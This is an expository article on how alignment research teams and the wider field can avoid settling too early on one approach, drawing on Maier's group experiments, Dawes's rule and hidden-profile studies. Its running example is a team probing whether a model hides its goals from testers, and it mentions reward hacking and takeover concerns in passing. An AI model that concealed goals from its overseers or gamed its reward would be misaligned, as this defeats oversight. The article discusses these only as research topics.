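# Structuring alignment research groups to avoid premature convergence on solutions

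## What premature convergence means in alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, do what people intend. Premature convergence means settling on one solution or approach before giving better ones a fair chance. It can affect a single researcher, a meeting or an entire field. It is hard for those involved to notice because they have stopped looking for alternatives and so don't see what they missed.

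The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts, organisation by organisation, about 600 full-time technical staff in 67 active organisations. Research teams choose much of what these people do, and they often work from a research agenda, which is a stated set of problems and a favoured way of attacking them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a published agenda for the AI developer Google DeepMind but none for its rival OpenAI. Workshops such as the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), which brought together more than 300 researchers, also shape priorities. Grantmakers decide which outside groups can work at all. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*,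 a December 2025 article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds.

### Why the problems are ill-structured

In an ill-structured problem, the goal, the causes or the test of success are themselves in dispute. Alignment has trouble with all of them.

A research group can converge too early on its goal. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three meanings of "aligned". A system may count as aligned if it reliably does the tasks its developers intend, if it does not create or worsen harmful social trends, or if it does not pursue undesirable ends of its own, up to taking control from people. Progress on one can set back another. For example, training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may object because the training also makes a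 possibly hostile system more competent.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of difficulty they face. In October 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave a talk at a conference of the Alignment Project, a funding programme. The write-up, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* (Lau and Irving, 2026), describes two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", a capable system finds and exploits any gap between what its makers specified and what they meant. Alignment there resembles computer security, and a partial solution is dangerous because it gives false comfort. In "Basinland", training has stable regions of good behaviour, and a system that starts near one can be steered the rest of the way, so partial solutions add up. Nobody knows which world is the real one, so competent researchers can disagree about whether the same partial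 fix helps.

The lack of a decisive test may be the most serious gap. In most sciences, rival theories predict different results, and researchers can eventually use experiments to decide between them. Alignment researchers care most about systems that do not exist yet, which they cannot test directly. The forum essay *Disagreements about Alignment* describes views on how much today's systems can reveal about future ones, ranging from nearly everything to nothing. Verification also has formal limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews proofs that no general procedure can decide whether a sufficiently expressive system has a given non-trivial alignment property on every possible input, and that a finite set of observations cannot generally certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs. These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that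 narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions.

Some writers use the term "wicked problem" for much the same situation. According to *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (2026), people come to understand a wicked problem only by acting on it, no evaluation fully settles whether a solution worked, and nobody can list the possible solutions in advance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the term to one part of the field's work, managing AI systems that automate AI research and so speed up their own improvement.

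All this makes an early mistake more harmful. A load test reveals a bad bridge design, but an alignment team that picks a poor approach may get encouraging results for years, because its measures of progress come from the same assumptions as the approach.

### A person, a meeting, a field

Suppose a team wants to find out whether a model is hiding its goals from its testers. One member has spent two years building probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Faced with this question, that researcher considers only how probes could answer it. The researcher has narrowed the options alone, without any pressure from colleagues.

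Suppose the whole team meets. Someone suggests a probe in the third minute, the others suggest improvements, and after an hour the team has a detailed plan for a probe. Two people came with different ideas and never mentioned them. In this case, the team converged prematurely because of the order of the conversation. It is an old rule of group work that nobody should propose solutions until the group has discussed the problem, and the rule is meant to prevent this.

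A field can concentrate on probes without any such meeting. Supervisors give students topics they know, funders back work they recognise, and shared software makes it easier to build another probe than to start on an alternative. Each of these choices may be sensible on its own. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes this mechanism in AI as a whole, where common tools and benchmarks gave language models momentum and narrowed the search for other designs.

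These cases are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Private writing before a discussion may bring out the two unspoken ideas, but it will not widen the search much if everyone in the room went through the same training programme. One case can even work against another, since a field may keep many approaches alive because each of its members stubbornly sticks to a different one.

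Early work may have channelled alignment research towards particular problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of the technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned philosophical worries into five research problems. They included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its makers wanted, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. Both are still major topics, perhaps because the paper fixed the field's attention early or because its problems were well chosen. The history alone is not enough to tell which.

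When researchers crowd into one approach, they can also miss its failures. According to *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025), most efforts use either behavioural methods, which examine a model's inputs and outputs, or representational methods, which examine its inner workings, and the two communities have little contact. If developers train a model on its outputs and then check only its outputs, the check may miss the same problems the training missed. The paper proposes combining methods that fail in different ways.

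### Exploring and exploiting

Convergence is not bad in itself, since a group that only tries new approaches never finishes any of them. Any group with limited time has to divide it between exploring, which means trying approaches of unknown value, and exploiting, which means getting more out of the best approach found so far.

A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose approach A yields 5 units of progress a month. Approach B is untried: it has a one-in-four chance of yielding 10 a month and otherwise yields nothing. On average B is worth 2.5, half as much as A, so a group that compares averages will never touch it. But suppose one month's trial reveals whether B works. With T months available, staying with A produces 5T. Trying B first, and keeping it only if it works, produces on average

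¼ × 10T + ¾ × 5(T − 1) = 6.25T − 3.75.

This is more than 5T when T is greater than 3, so the group should stay with A if it has two months left and try B if it has a year.

The result depends on the trial being informative. If a month's work on B doesn't show the group whether B is any good, the group will go back to A, having lost an average of 2.5 units. In ill-structured problems, uncertainty about which approach is best makes exploring more valuable, but the lack of a test makes it harder to benefit from what the group learns. Better tests, even partial ones, raise the value of every alternative a group might try.

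Some measurements exist for alignment problems that have a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), teams of AI agents proposed training methods to correct known failures. Across ten runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. The rest came in the later, more uniform phase, so stopping early would have lost it. The paper credits the exploratory phase with most of the gain. That interpretation is uncertain because early gains come more easily in almost any search, and the measured variety of methods fell only slightly over the runs.

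### Has alignment converged too soon?

Lau and Irving are concerned that alignment research so far amounts to a few thousand person-years, and that a handful of approaches account for most of it. They conclude that the field needs people from other disciplines, such as complexity theorists, economists and cognitive scientists, and not just more people doing the same things. They compare alignment to theoretical computer science, where a single new idea has sometimes made an apparently impossible problem easy. They argue that a field that has tried few angles may have a better chance than a mature one of finding such an idea.

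A simple calculation supports the figure for total effort. In the field-growth count, technical staff grew by 21% a year, and a workforce that reached about 600 at that rate has put in roughly 600 × 1.21 ÷ 0.21, or 3,500, person-years. This estimate is rough because the count projects each organisation's present size back to its founding, which inflates the early years. Readers of the post also objected that the count lists too few people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

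The claim about concentration is harder to check, because it depends on what counts as one approach. In the same count, about 120 people work at organisations labelled as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models), and 8 work at active organisations working on agent foundations (the mathematics of goal-directed systems). But each organisation has only one label, so all 40 Anthropic staff in the count fall under interpretability, although Arb Research lists separate Anthropic teams for control, evaluation, model character and several other subjects.

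Alignment research can span many agendas while its researchers are concentrated in a few. Arb Research's review needs some 800 links to cover one year's work, and its agendas rest on quite different assumptions about how AI will develop. People who dispute that the field is a monoculture can cite this variety. But the review also estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work "in some sense" on adjusting the outputs of existing models, compared with between 10 and 50 on unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model.

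Irving defended the field against the charge of uniformity in older forum comments, which describe arriving with different tools and intuitions from those already in it. The comments also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell as someone who knew the founding arguments well and held different views on the details. Irving has since left the institute and co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that spreads its work over learning theory, complexity theory, philosophy and other areas. In a June 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, Irving said that AI companies do hardly any theory because decades of success have led them to trust experiments, but also described real differences between the companies. Anthropic tries to give its models a unified character guided by general values, while OpenAI relies more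 on a large set of rules. Whether this looks like concentration or competition depends on whether "training a model's character" is counted as one approach or divided into more specific ones.

Irving's plan for Resolution also shows a limit on diversity. Each area is meant to have a team large enough to make real progress, which restricts how many areas Resolution can pursue. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. The case for a portfolio, rather than exploiting one approach, holds on that timeline only because, in Irving's view, neither Resolution nor the companies know which approach will work.

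This evidence supports a moderate version of the complaint. Staff do cluster in a few kinds of work, but whether they clustered *too soon* depends on how good the neglected approaches would have been, which nobody knows.

### When agreement is evidence

Another reply accepts that researchers have converged and treats this as good news, since an agenda that people reach separately may be right. Readers have attributed this view to John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, based on the 2022 podcast interview AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, but Wentworth's claim there was narrower. Wentworth described working on "basically the same problem" as two other theorists, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, and called this "convergent evolution" because they had come from very different directions. Wentworth also remarked that people's views grow more alike the longer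 they work in the field, which leans towards treating convergence as a good sign, but did not call it one. The three had converged on the question of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from, but had not agreed on an answer.

How informative such agreement is depends on how people reached it. Suppose a researcher is twice as likely to favour an approach if it is sound as if it is not. One endorsement then doubles the odds that the approach is sound, and three independent endorsements multiply the odds by eight. If two of the three people copied the third, the odds only double. If all three chose the approach because it had funding, and would have chosen it whether or not it was sound, their agreement does not change the odds.

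Real cases lie somewhere in between. Wentworth told AXRP about reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays in college, following the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, for years, and attending its 2019 summer programme. Wentworth argued that many others with the same exposure, including MIRI employees, came to different views. This counts against simple copying, but it does not establish independence. Wentworth also picked the three names after the fact, from a field that then had about 300 technical staff, where some such coincidence was likely. The drift towards agreement over time may also have occurred because people who disagree with a field's outlook are the first to leave it. Irving similarly acknowledged never having held developed views for long before spending months talking to Christiano, despite the different starting point.

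Alignment researchers often share the same influences. Transformer describes a field where a tight circle of donors connected to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, funds much of the research and the training programmes, and where researchers and funders live in the same few cities. These ties help people recruit and exchange results quickly, but they also make agreement harder to interpret. The recent surge in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations) is an example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge misguided and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. This is his opinion, and Google DeepMind's decision in late 2025 to pull back from some of this work shows that a popular approach can lose ground. But as long as money and mentors draw people towards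 a subject, the number of people working on it is weak evidence of its promise.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about avoiding premature convergence comes from outside alignment. Psychologists have observed groups that propose solutions early or late, and have counted the favourable and unfavourable comments each proposal receives. Other experiments examine what people withhold once colleagues have stated a preference, and how seeing other people's ideas affects their own. Trials of the nominal group technique test a meeting procedure of silent writing, round-robin listing, clarification and private voting. Trials of the Delphi method test repeated anonymous questionnaires, in which experts see a summary of the answers and may revise their own. Studies in laboratories and organisations examine problem-formulation protocols, which require groups to work out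 goals, obstacles and causes before choosing a solution.

Researchers use mathematical models and network experiments to study how freely groups should share results while they are still searching for a solution. With teams of AI research agents, experimenters can run the same search many times and watch it narrow. Case reports from alignment teams and training programmes describe how researchers choose their projects. Records from agenda-setting workshops and expert surveys show how a field states its priorities, and studies of grantmaking panels examine how funding rules affect unusual proposals.

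## Experiments on groups that propose solutions early

Norman Maier, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, studied small problem-solving groups through the 1950s and 1960s. In some of the tasks, participants played workers and their foreman in a simulated workplace dispute. Maier (1967) combined the results in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* to explain why groups often make poor use of what their members know.

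In principle, a group should search more widely than one person. Maier observed that people persist with one approach even when another would be simpler, but that different people persist with different approaches. For example, one researcher studying an infectious disease may try to make people immune, another may try to destroy the carrier of the germ, and a third may try to change the environment so that the germ dies before it reaches anyone. Nobody can know in advance which approach will work best. Meeting could help each researcher look beyond their own approach, provided the group hears all three before committing to one.

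Maier found several reasons why groups might not find the best solution. Members want others to accept them, so they keep quiet when they disagree. In a 1952 study by Maier and Solem, minority opinions had little influence in groups without a leader, even when the minority was right. Once a group has several proposals, members take sides and try to win the argument rather than find the best answer. Some people also gain influence by talking more or by holding out until the others tire, which has nothing to do with how well they solve problems.

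### The valence index

In 1964 Maier and his colleague Richard Hoffman published a way to measure when a group stops searching. They recorded groups of three or four people and classified the comments on each proposed solution. A solution's valence index is the number of favourable comments it has received minus the number of unfavourable ones. Neutral descriptions and exploratory remarks do not count.

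Maier reports that about 85% of the time, the groups adopted the first solution to reach +15 and every member was satisfied with it, regardless of its quality. The groups seldom seriously considered a better solution introduced after that point. The threshold stayed at roughly 15 across different problems and small differences in group size. Maier took it to mark the moment when a group turns from collecting ideas to making a decision.

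Suppose a member of the team looking for a model's hidden goals suggests a probe. Over the next twenty minutes, the probe receives 20 favourable comments and 4 unfavourable ones, for an index of +16. Another member then makes a better suggestion, which is to first train a model with a hidden goal that the team knows and see which methods can find it. This gets 5 favourable comments and 1 unfavourable one, for an index of +4. If Maier's figures apply, the team will probably choose the probe, even though the 12-point gap mostly reflects how long the team has spent on each idea.

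The index also gives every comment equal weight and ignores who made it. One of the four objections to the probe may have been fatal, for instance that nobody could tell whether its answers were correct, but it lowers the index by one point, just as a trivial complaint would. One enthusiast could have made 12 of the 20 favourable comments while two colleagues said nothing. Maier warned that a vocal minority can push a solution over the threshold in this way.

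A little arithmetic shows how much a head start is worth. Suppose the first proposal gains *a* points a minute, and a second proposal, raised *d* minutes later, gains *b* points a minute. The first reaches 15 after 15/*a* minutes and the second after *d* + 15/*b*. The second wins only if

*d* < 15/*a* − 15/*b*.

If the first proposal gains one point a minute and the second gains two, the second must arrive within seven and a half minutes of the first to win. If both gain support at the same rate, any delay is enough to lose. Real discussions are less regular than this, but a group can expect to remove the head start by holding back its proposals until everyone is ready. This gives a good idea an equal chance, but it does not make the better proposal gain support faster. Maier found that valence was independent of quality, so the group still needs some other way to recognise a good idea.

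The 85% figure does not establish that favourable comments cause a group to adopt a solution, because people praise what they already prefer. Three members who arrive with the same opinion will reach +15 quickly, but they would have chosen that solution anyway. *A valence-based account of group interaction and decision making* addresses this possibility by dividing discussion into two stages. At first, comments reflect members' existing opinions. After a group solution emerges, the theory predicts that group-level influences take over.

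Hoffman and Kleinman (1994), in *Individual and Group in Group Problem Solving the Valence Model Redressed*, used 42 decision-making groups to compare Hoffman's group model with versions of a more individual model that McPhee, Poole and Seibold proposed in 1982. The individual model predicted some of what happened, but the group model consistently accounted for more. This is some evidence that a group develops a momentum of its own, although Hoffman had helped to create the theory being tested. A stronger test would be to have confederates praise a randomly chosen proposal and see whether the group then adopted it more often.

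### Getting past the first solution

One of Maier's remedies is to ask a group for a second solution after it has settled on a first. In experiments published in 1960, Maier and Hoffman did this with groups that had untrained leaders, and the second solution tended to be better than the first. Maier thought that the dominant member, usually the leader, had largely determined the first solution, and that this person stopped dominating after winning, which let the others contribute.

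Other explanations are possible, since the groups had spent longer on the problem by the time they produced a second solution and had learned something from the first. Maier's summary does not separate these effects from the loss of a dominant voice. This may not matter much to a group deciding how to run a meeting, because asking for another solution takes little effort, whatever the reason it works.

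A second solution can help even if it is no better than the first on average. Suppose two solutions have independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. One solution scores 50 on average, while the better of the two scores about 67. The group gains those 17 points only if it can tell which solution is better, since choosing at random still gives an average of 50. Alignment teams often lack a decisive test, so they can expect to gain less from a second solution than a group whose answers someone can score.

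Another remedy is for the leader to separate the aspects of a problem and have everyone explore the same one at the same time. In a free discussion, one member may be describing the causes of a problem while another worries about costs and a third defends a solution. They seem to disagree, but they are talking about different things. In 1957 Maier and Maier compared free discussion with the leader-guided method, which they called "developmental" discussion. Groups that followed a systematic procedure of this kind produced better solutions. In 1960 Maier and Hoffman tried to improve the results further by training the discussion leaders.

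In 1962, Maier and Solem tested the related idea of turning a choice into a problem. Members of a group choosing between two options tend to argue for one or the other. The leader can instead ask what goal the options serve and what obstacles stand in the way. Maier noticed that people who disagree about solutions are often trying to solve different problems, and that they cooperate more easily once they agree on the goal and the obstacles. Maier reports that when leaders delayed talk of solutions in this way, groups produced better solutions and were more willing to accept them.

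Another of Maier's exercises illustrates how the question can restrict the answers. A crew of drivers is about to receive one new truck. Supervisors in the telephone industry, where this situation really occurs, weighed everyone's needs and gave the truck to one driver, and the rest complained that this was unfair. When crews made the decision themselves, they typically traded trucks so that several people ended up with a better one. If there are five drivers and the new truck replaces the oldest of their five, "Who should get the new truck?" has 5 answers, while "Who should drive which truck?" has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120. The supervisors never thought of reallocating all the trucks, perhaps because they were asking the narrower question. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question, since the crews also knew their own wishes and had a stake in the result.

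All these procedures depend heavily on the leader. Maier compared a good leader to the ring of nerves that coordinates a starfish's arms. The leader should write suggestions on a board without judging them, protect members who hold minority views, and summarise. A leader may supply information but should not promote a solution, or even think about solutions during the discussion. This is hard for someone running a research team, who often has the strongest views in the room. The position itself may add to the difficulty, since Hoffman and Maier found, in a manuscript still unpublished in 1967, that merely appointing people as leaders caused them to dominate. A team could avoid this difficulty by having someone without a favoured proposal run the discussion.

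### How the rule reached alignment research

The psychologist Robyn Dawes condensed Maier's work into a rule in the 1988 textbook *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*, writing that Maier told groups, "Do not propose solutions until the problem has been discussed as thoroughly as possible". According to Dawes, when people propose solutions immediately, the discussion turns to the merits of those solutions, their proposers become attached to them, and nobody suggests anything better. *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* (Yudkowsky, 2007) quotes the passage at length.

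Dawes illustrated the rule with a role-playing experiment. Three workers on an assembly line rotate among three jobs of differing difficulty. The most able and most dominant worker insists on rotating to avoid boredom. The least able worker does the harder jobs badly but goes along with the rotation. An efficiency expert calculates that productivity would rise by 20% if each worker stayed in the job that best matched their ability, and recommends that they stop rotating. The three workers and a foreman then discuss the recommendation.

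Groups without the rule immediately began arguing about whether productivity mattered more than the workers' freedom and interest in their jobs. Groups with the rule were much more likely to notice a third possibility, in which the two abler workers rotate between the harder jobs and the least able keeps the easiest one. This raises productivity by 19%, one percentage point less than the expert's gain, and spares the ablest worker most of the boredom. Dawes does not give the number of groups or the proportion that found the solution.

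The result fits Maier's point about turning choices into problems. The expert has asked the workers a yes-or-no question, and a group that takes sides on it has no reason to look for a third answer. If the group first asks why the workers rotate, it will learn that one is avoiding boredom and another would rather not rotate at all.

Dawes presented this as a case with an objectively good solution, but the expert's plan is more productive, and the compromise is better only because boredom matters too. Dawes had less evidence for harder and more open-ended problems. Dawes had often used the rule when leading groups and thought it helped, but admitted having "no objective criterion" for judging how well those groups did.

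The experiment is hard to trace. One reader of Yudkowsky's post could not find the passage in a copy of Dawes's book, and another reported that it seemed to be missing from the second edition. The post cites pages 55–56 of the first edition, so the passage may have been cut when the book was revised. The first reader also searched for a publication by Maier that matched Dawes's description. Maier often used a problem about changing work procedures, but the reader found no paper describing this experiment. Without that paper, anyone who cites the experiment is relying on Dawes's summary.

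Yudkowsky applied the rule to AI and asserted that the tendency to answer too soon gets worse as problems get harder. The post's extreme example is designing an AI that has a good effect on the world, a problem that most people are said to settle "within fifteen seconds". When a reader who worked in AI objected, Yudkowsky replied that this described people met casually in Silicon Valley or in online chat rooms. Most AI researchers knew better, Yudkowsky said, but might still make the mistake with the harder question of making AI safe. These claims are based on experience, and the post offers no data on how alignment researchers behave.

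The post also applied a rule for meetings to individuals. Yudkowsky argued that people have usually made up their minds by the time they can guess what they will decide, and recommended trying to delay even thinking of an answer. As evidence, the post cites 24 people who predicted which of two options they would choose. On average, they gave the option they thought likelier a probability of 66%. If that had been accurate, about 8 would have chosen the other option, but only 1 did. This is good evidence that people are more settled than they realise, but it does not show that they would choose better if they waited. Maier's experiments did not show this either, because they concerned groups.

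### Telling people to wait

Groups may find the rule hard to follow. One reader of the post had tried it in casual settings, and people nearly always asked to propose just one solution, promising not to get attached to it. Another reader could not imagine what ten minutes of discussion without solutions would sound like, and asked for a transcript.

When an experimenter gives groups an instruction and sees little improvement, there are two possible reasons. The groups may have followed the instruction without benefit, or they may have ignored it. Suppose thorough discussion of the problem really does raise a group's chance of finding a good solution from 40% to 70%, but only one in five groups does what it is told. Among the instructed groups, the proportion that succeeds is then

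0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%.

A benefit of 30 percentage points has shrunk to 6, which a small experiment could easily miss. Looking only at the groups that followed the rule would not fix this, because patient and capable groups may find it easier to follow and would have done better anyway. Randomly assigning some groups a facilitator who enforces the rule would be more informative.

A team lead who plans to announce the rule at the start of a meeting should expect something like the 6 points, while the 30-point figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to bring in a facilitator. A disappointing result from instructions alone would therefore be evidence against announcing the rule, but would provide little evidence about whether discussing the problem first is a good idea.

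Maier's own conclusions favour enforcement. He attributed the improvements to leaders who managed the discussion, and complained that unskilled leaders end discussions early because they are too anxious to reach a solution. In *Microfoundations of Problem Solving*, directing people's attention to how they framed a problem made them think more about restructuring it, while directing their attention to implementation made them think more about the consequences of a solution. Both kinds of thinking are useful, and a group that concentrates on one may neglect the other.

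A weaker version of the rule may be easier to keep. Several readers of Yudkowsky's post suggested writing down solutions as they come up, then returning to the problem. One had learned this in a course on TRIZ, a problem-solving technique, where the instructors also recommended using early solutions to examine the problem further. Another reader, who designs systems, asks clients how they would know that their problem had been solved, and rephrases the question until someone answers it. A bad proposal can apparently also reveal a lot about a problem, as long as nobody intends to adopt it. The same reader once handed a client a pen, asked whether it was the solution, and wrote down the client's reasons for saying no as requirements.

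Another reader worried that the rule would lead to endless analysis. Someone pointed out in reply that how long to spend on a problem and how to divide that time are separate questions. In Dawes's story, the rule only affected how groups used the first part of a meeting they were having anyway. But if a team spends fifty minutes of an hour analyzing the problem, it has ten left to find solutions and look for their flaws.

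### Whether criticism matters more than order

This trade-off matters because some research on group communication suggests that finding flaws is the most valuable part of a discussion. Functional theory tries to predict how well groups perform from the tasks they carry out. *A Communication-Ecological Account of Groups* lists the theory's five tasks for a decision-making group: understanding the problem, identifying the minimum that a solution must achieve, finding relevant and feasible alternatives, examining them against those requirements, and choosing the one that fits best.

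The theory's founders originally considered all the tasks equally important. According to the outline on A First Look, a website that accompanies a communication textbook, later research pointed to evaluating the negative consequences of the alternatives as by far the most important task for reaching a good decision. Randy Hirokawa, one of the theory's main proponents, now treats evaluating negative consequences and evaluating positive consequences as separate tasks. According to the same outline, the order of the tasks is not the main issue, as long as the group completes them all.

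This seems to conflict with Maier's view that the order is central, because it implies that a group can begin with a solution and still decide well if it goes back to analyse the problem and then seriously criticises the solution. It also implies that the probe team would have done better to investigate its four objections than to delay the first proposal. However, groups that have committed to a solution may be the least likely to go back, which is why Maier cared about order.

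Functional theory gives Maier some support on hard problems. Hirokawa found that groups that solve especially difficult problems often start by analyzing the problem and then set goals. This order may help, or capable groups may simply prefer it. A sensible way to combine the two findings is to start with the problem, reserve time at the end for criticism, and treat a serious objection as something to resolve rather than as one point to subtract from a total.

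### How far the experiments reach

The evidence for Maier's account comes largely from one circle of researchers. Maier is an author of 25 of the 39 works the 1967 paper cites, and close collaborators wrote several of the others. The paper gives neither the sample sizes nor the size of the improvements for the experiments on second solutions, developmental discussion or choices turned into problems. The direction of the effects is plausible, and results from several different procedures support it, but the paper provides no basis for estimating how much a research team would gain.

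Laboratory groups also differ from research teams. *A Communication-Ecological Account of Groups* criticises studies of functional theory for using groups with no shared history outside the experiment, and for assuming that a problem has fixed features and a rational solution. Colleagues in an alignment team know one another's views before a meeting starts. Their reputations and careers depend on particular approaches, so they may be attached to a solution long before anyone proposes it. A rule for the first half-hour of a meeting cannot do much about that. They may also hold facts that their colleagues lack, as in a hidden profile, where the group can identify the best option only if members pool what they know.

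An alignment problem can take years, and if it is a wicked problem, a team cannot fully understand it through discussion before trying a solution. The team might still apply the rule about delaying proposals to its commitments instead, by running small trials of several approaches before assigning most of its staff to one.

Maier's measure of success also fits alignment research poorly. Many of the problems were about fairness and cooperation at work, where a mediocre plan that everyone supports can work better than an excellent one that they resent, so Maier reasonably counted acceptance as part of a good solution. A crew that is happy with its trucks has solved most of its problem. An alignment team's enthusiasm for a training method may help the team carry it out, but it doesn't affect whether the method makes a model safe.

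## Experiments on stated preferences and shared ideas

A rule against early proposals gives a team time to discuss a problem, but its members may spend that time repeating what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this failure with hidden-profile tasks.

Suppose the team looking for a model's hidden goals has three researchers and can run only one project. Option A is the probe, and option B is the test on a model whose hidden goal the team already knows. A has four merits, and all three researchers know them. B has six, but each researcher knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each researcher therefore arrives at the meeting knowing four merits of A and two of B. If the merits matter equally, B is the better project, but all three would vote for A at the start of the meeting.

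Discussion may not reveal this. Suppose each researcher has a 40% chance of mentioning any merit they know. All three people know each merit of A, so the chance that it comes up is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Only one person knows each merit of B, so the chance that it comes up is 40%. On average, the group hears 3.1 merits of A and 2.4 of B, so A still looks better even though nobody has argued unfairly. B comes out ahead only if each person mentions more than about 63% of what they know.

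In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) proposed that discussions favour widely known facts for this reason. They also expected people to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. In the example, both tendencies work against B.

They tested this with groups of four students who had to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight positive attributes and four negative ones, while each rival had four of each. In 18 groups, every student read all the attributes, and 83% of these groups chose the best candidate. In another 38 groups, each student read only two of the best candidate's positive attributes but all four negative ones. Each group as a whole still had all the information, but only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate.

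Discussion did little to correct the students' first impressions. Where the facts led most of them to favour the same rival, its support rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Seven of the 38 groups found the best candidate, and in all seven at least two members had favoured that candidate from the start. The experimenters had warned all the students that their colleagues might know things they did not, so they had a reason to ask.

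Other researchers have replicated the result several times. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups still chose the inferior option most of the time even though their members had common goals and financial incentives. Conflicting interests and lack of effort are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis combined 65 hidden-profile studies. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports its main correlations. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared facts made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56 (about 31% of the variation in decision quality). The share of discussion that concerned unshared facts had a weaker correlation with decision quality, at 0.25 (about 6% of the variation). Whether each fact comes up at all seems to matter more than how long the group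 discusses it, but careful groups may both share more and decide better for other reasons.

### Announcing preferences first

Many meetings begin with everyone saying which option they favour. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, ran four experiments on how this affects people's ability to solve a hidden profile. In the first three, people read partial information about some candidates and then received the facts that their supposed colleagues held. Some were also shown invented preferences for those colleagues. According to Nicholson and colleagues, 61% of the people who were not shown others' preferences found the best candidate, compared with 28% of those who were.

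The fourth experiment used 60 real groups of three students each. Of the groups told to exchange facts before preferences, 40% found the best candidate, compared with 7% of the groups that exchanged preferences first.

The researchers traced the effect to people paying less attention to later facts once they knew what their colleagues preferred. *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) describes a memory test that supported this explanation. The first two experiments ruled out two others, that people were defending their positions or that the extra information overloaded them. In the third, knowing others' preferences did harm even when one colleague favoured the right candidate.

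Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions start with members stating their preferences. A team that does the same could easily exchange facts first, since this only reorders a conversation it would have anyway. But most of the groups that exchanged facts first still chose the wrong candidate.

### Why pooling the facts is not enough

People can fail a hidden profile task even without meeting as a group. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people misleading partial information and then the record of a discussion in which a group had shared all the information. Most still failed to identify the best option. They judged facts that supported their first choice to be better than facts that contradicted it.

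This does not require dishonesty. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) suggests that people accept a fact that fits their beliefs without much checking, but look more closely at one that doesn't and so find more weaknesses in it.

Faulmüller and colleagues also removed the discussion format. They divided the facts about three candidates for a professorship into three lists. Sixteen people read one list, chose a candidate, then read the other two lists and chose again. Only 25% chose the best candidate in their second choice. Another 18 people read all three lists before choosing, and 78% of them chose the best candidate. When real groups of three worked on the task, 1 group in 15 succeeded.

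The researchers used the 25% figure to estimate how well groups would do if they exchanged every fact perfectly. Suppose each of three members independently has a 25% chance of recognising the best option after hearing everything, and anyone who recognises it can always convince the others. The group then succeeds with probability

1 − 0.75³ = 58%.

If the group decides by majority vote instead, it needs at least two such members, and the probability falls to 16%. Many groups would therefore still reach the wrong answer even if the meeting worked differently. The estimate comes from only 16 people, and the first list they read was labeled "Your information", which may have made them more attached to it.

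The 78% figure suggests a remedy that a team can apply before the meeting. If each member writes down what they know, and everyone reads the combined list before choosing, fewer people will have an early choice to defend. This will help most with new questions, since a researcher who has spent two years building probes, for example, has already chosen an approach.

The experimenters told these participants that one candidate was clearly the best, so a person who saw why could hope to prove it. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* raises the possibility that groups overlook fewer unshared facts when they believe the task has a demonstrably correct answer. Alignment researchers often disagree about what would count as proof, so the assumption that one correct member convinces everyone is probably too optimistic for them.

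### Real disagreement

Disagreement within groups did not help them choose the best candidate in an experiment by Stasser and Titus, although it might have if early agreement stops people from examining the facts. To create disagreement, they gave half of a group facts that favoured one inferior candidate and the other half facts that favoured another. Only 12% of these groups chose the best candidate, against 24% of groups whose members all had facts that favoured the same inferior candidate, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

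*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports a stronger test. Students read partial information about four candidates for an airline pilot job and said which one they preferred. The experimenters then used these real preferences to form 135 groups of three.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
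|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts from the start | 19 | 100% |

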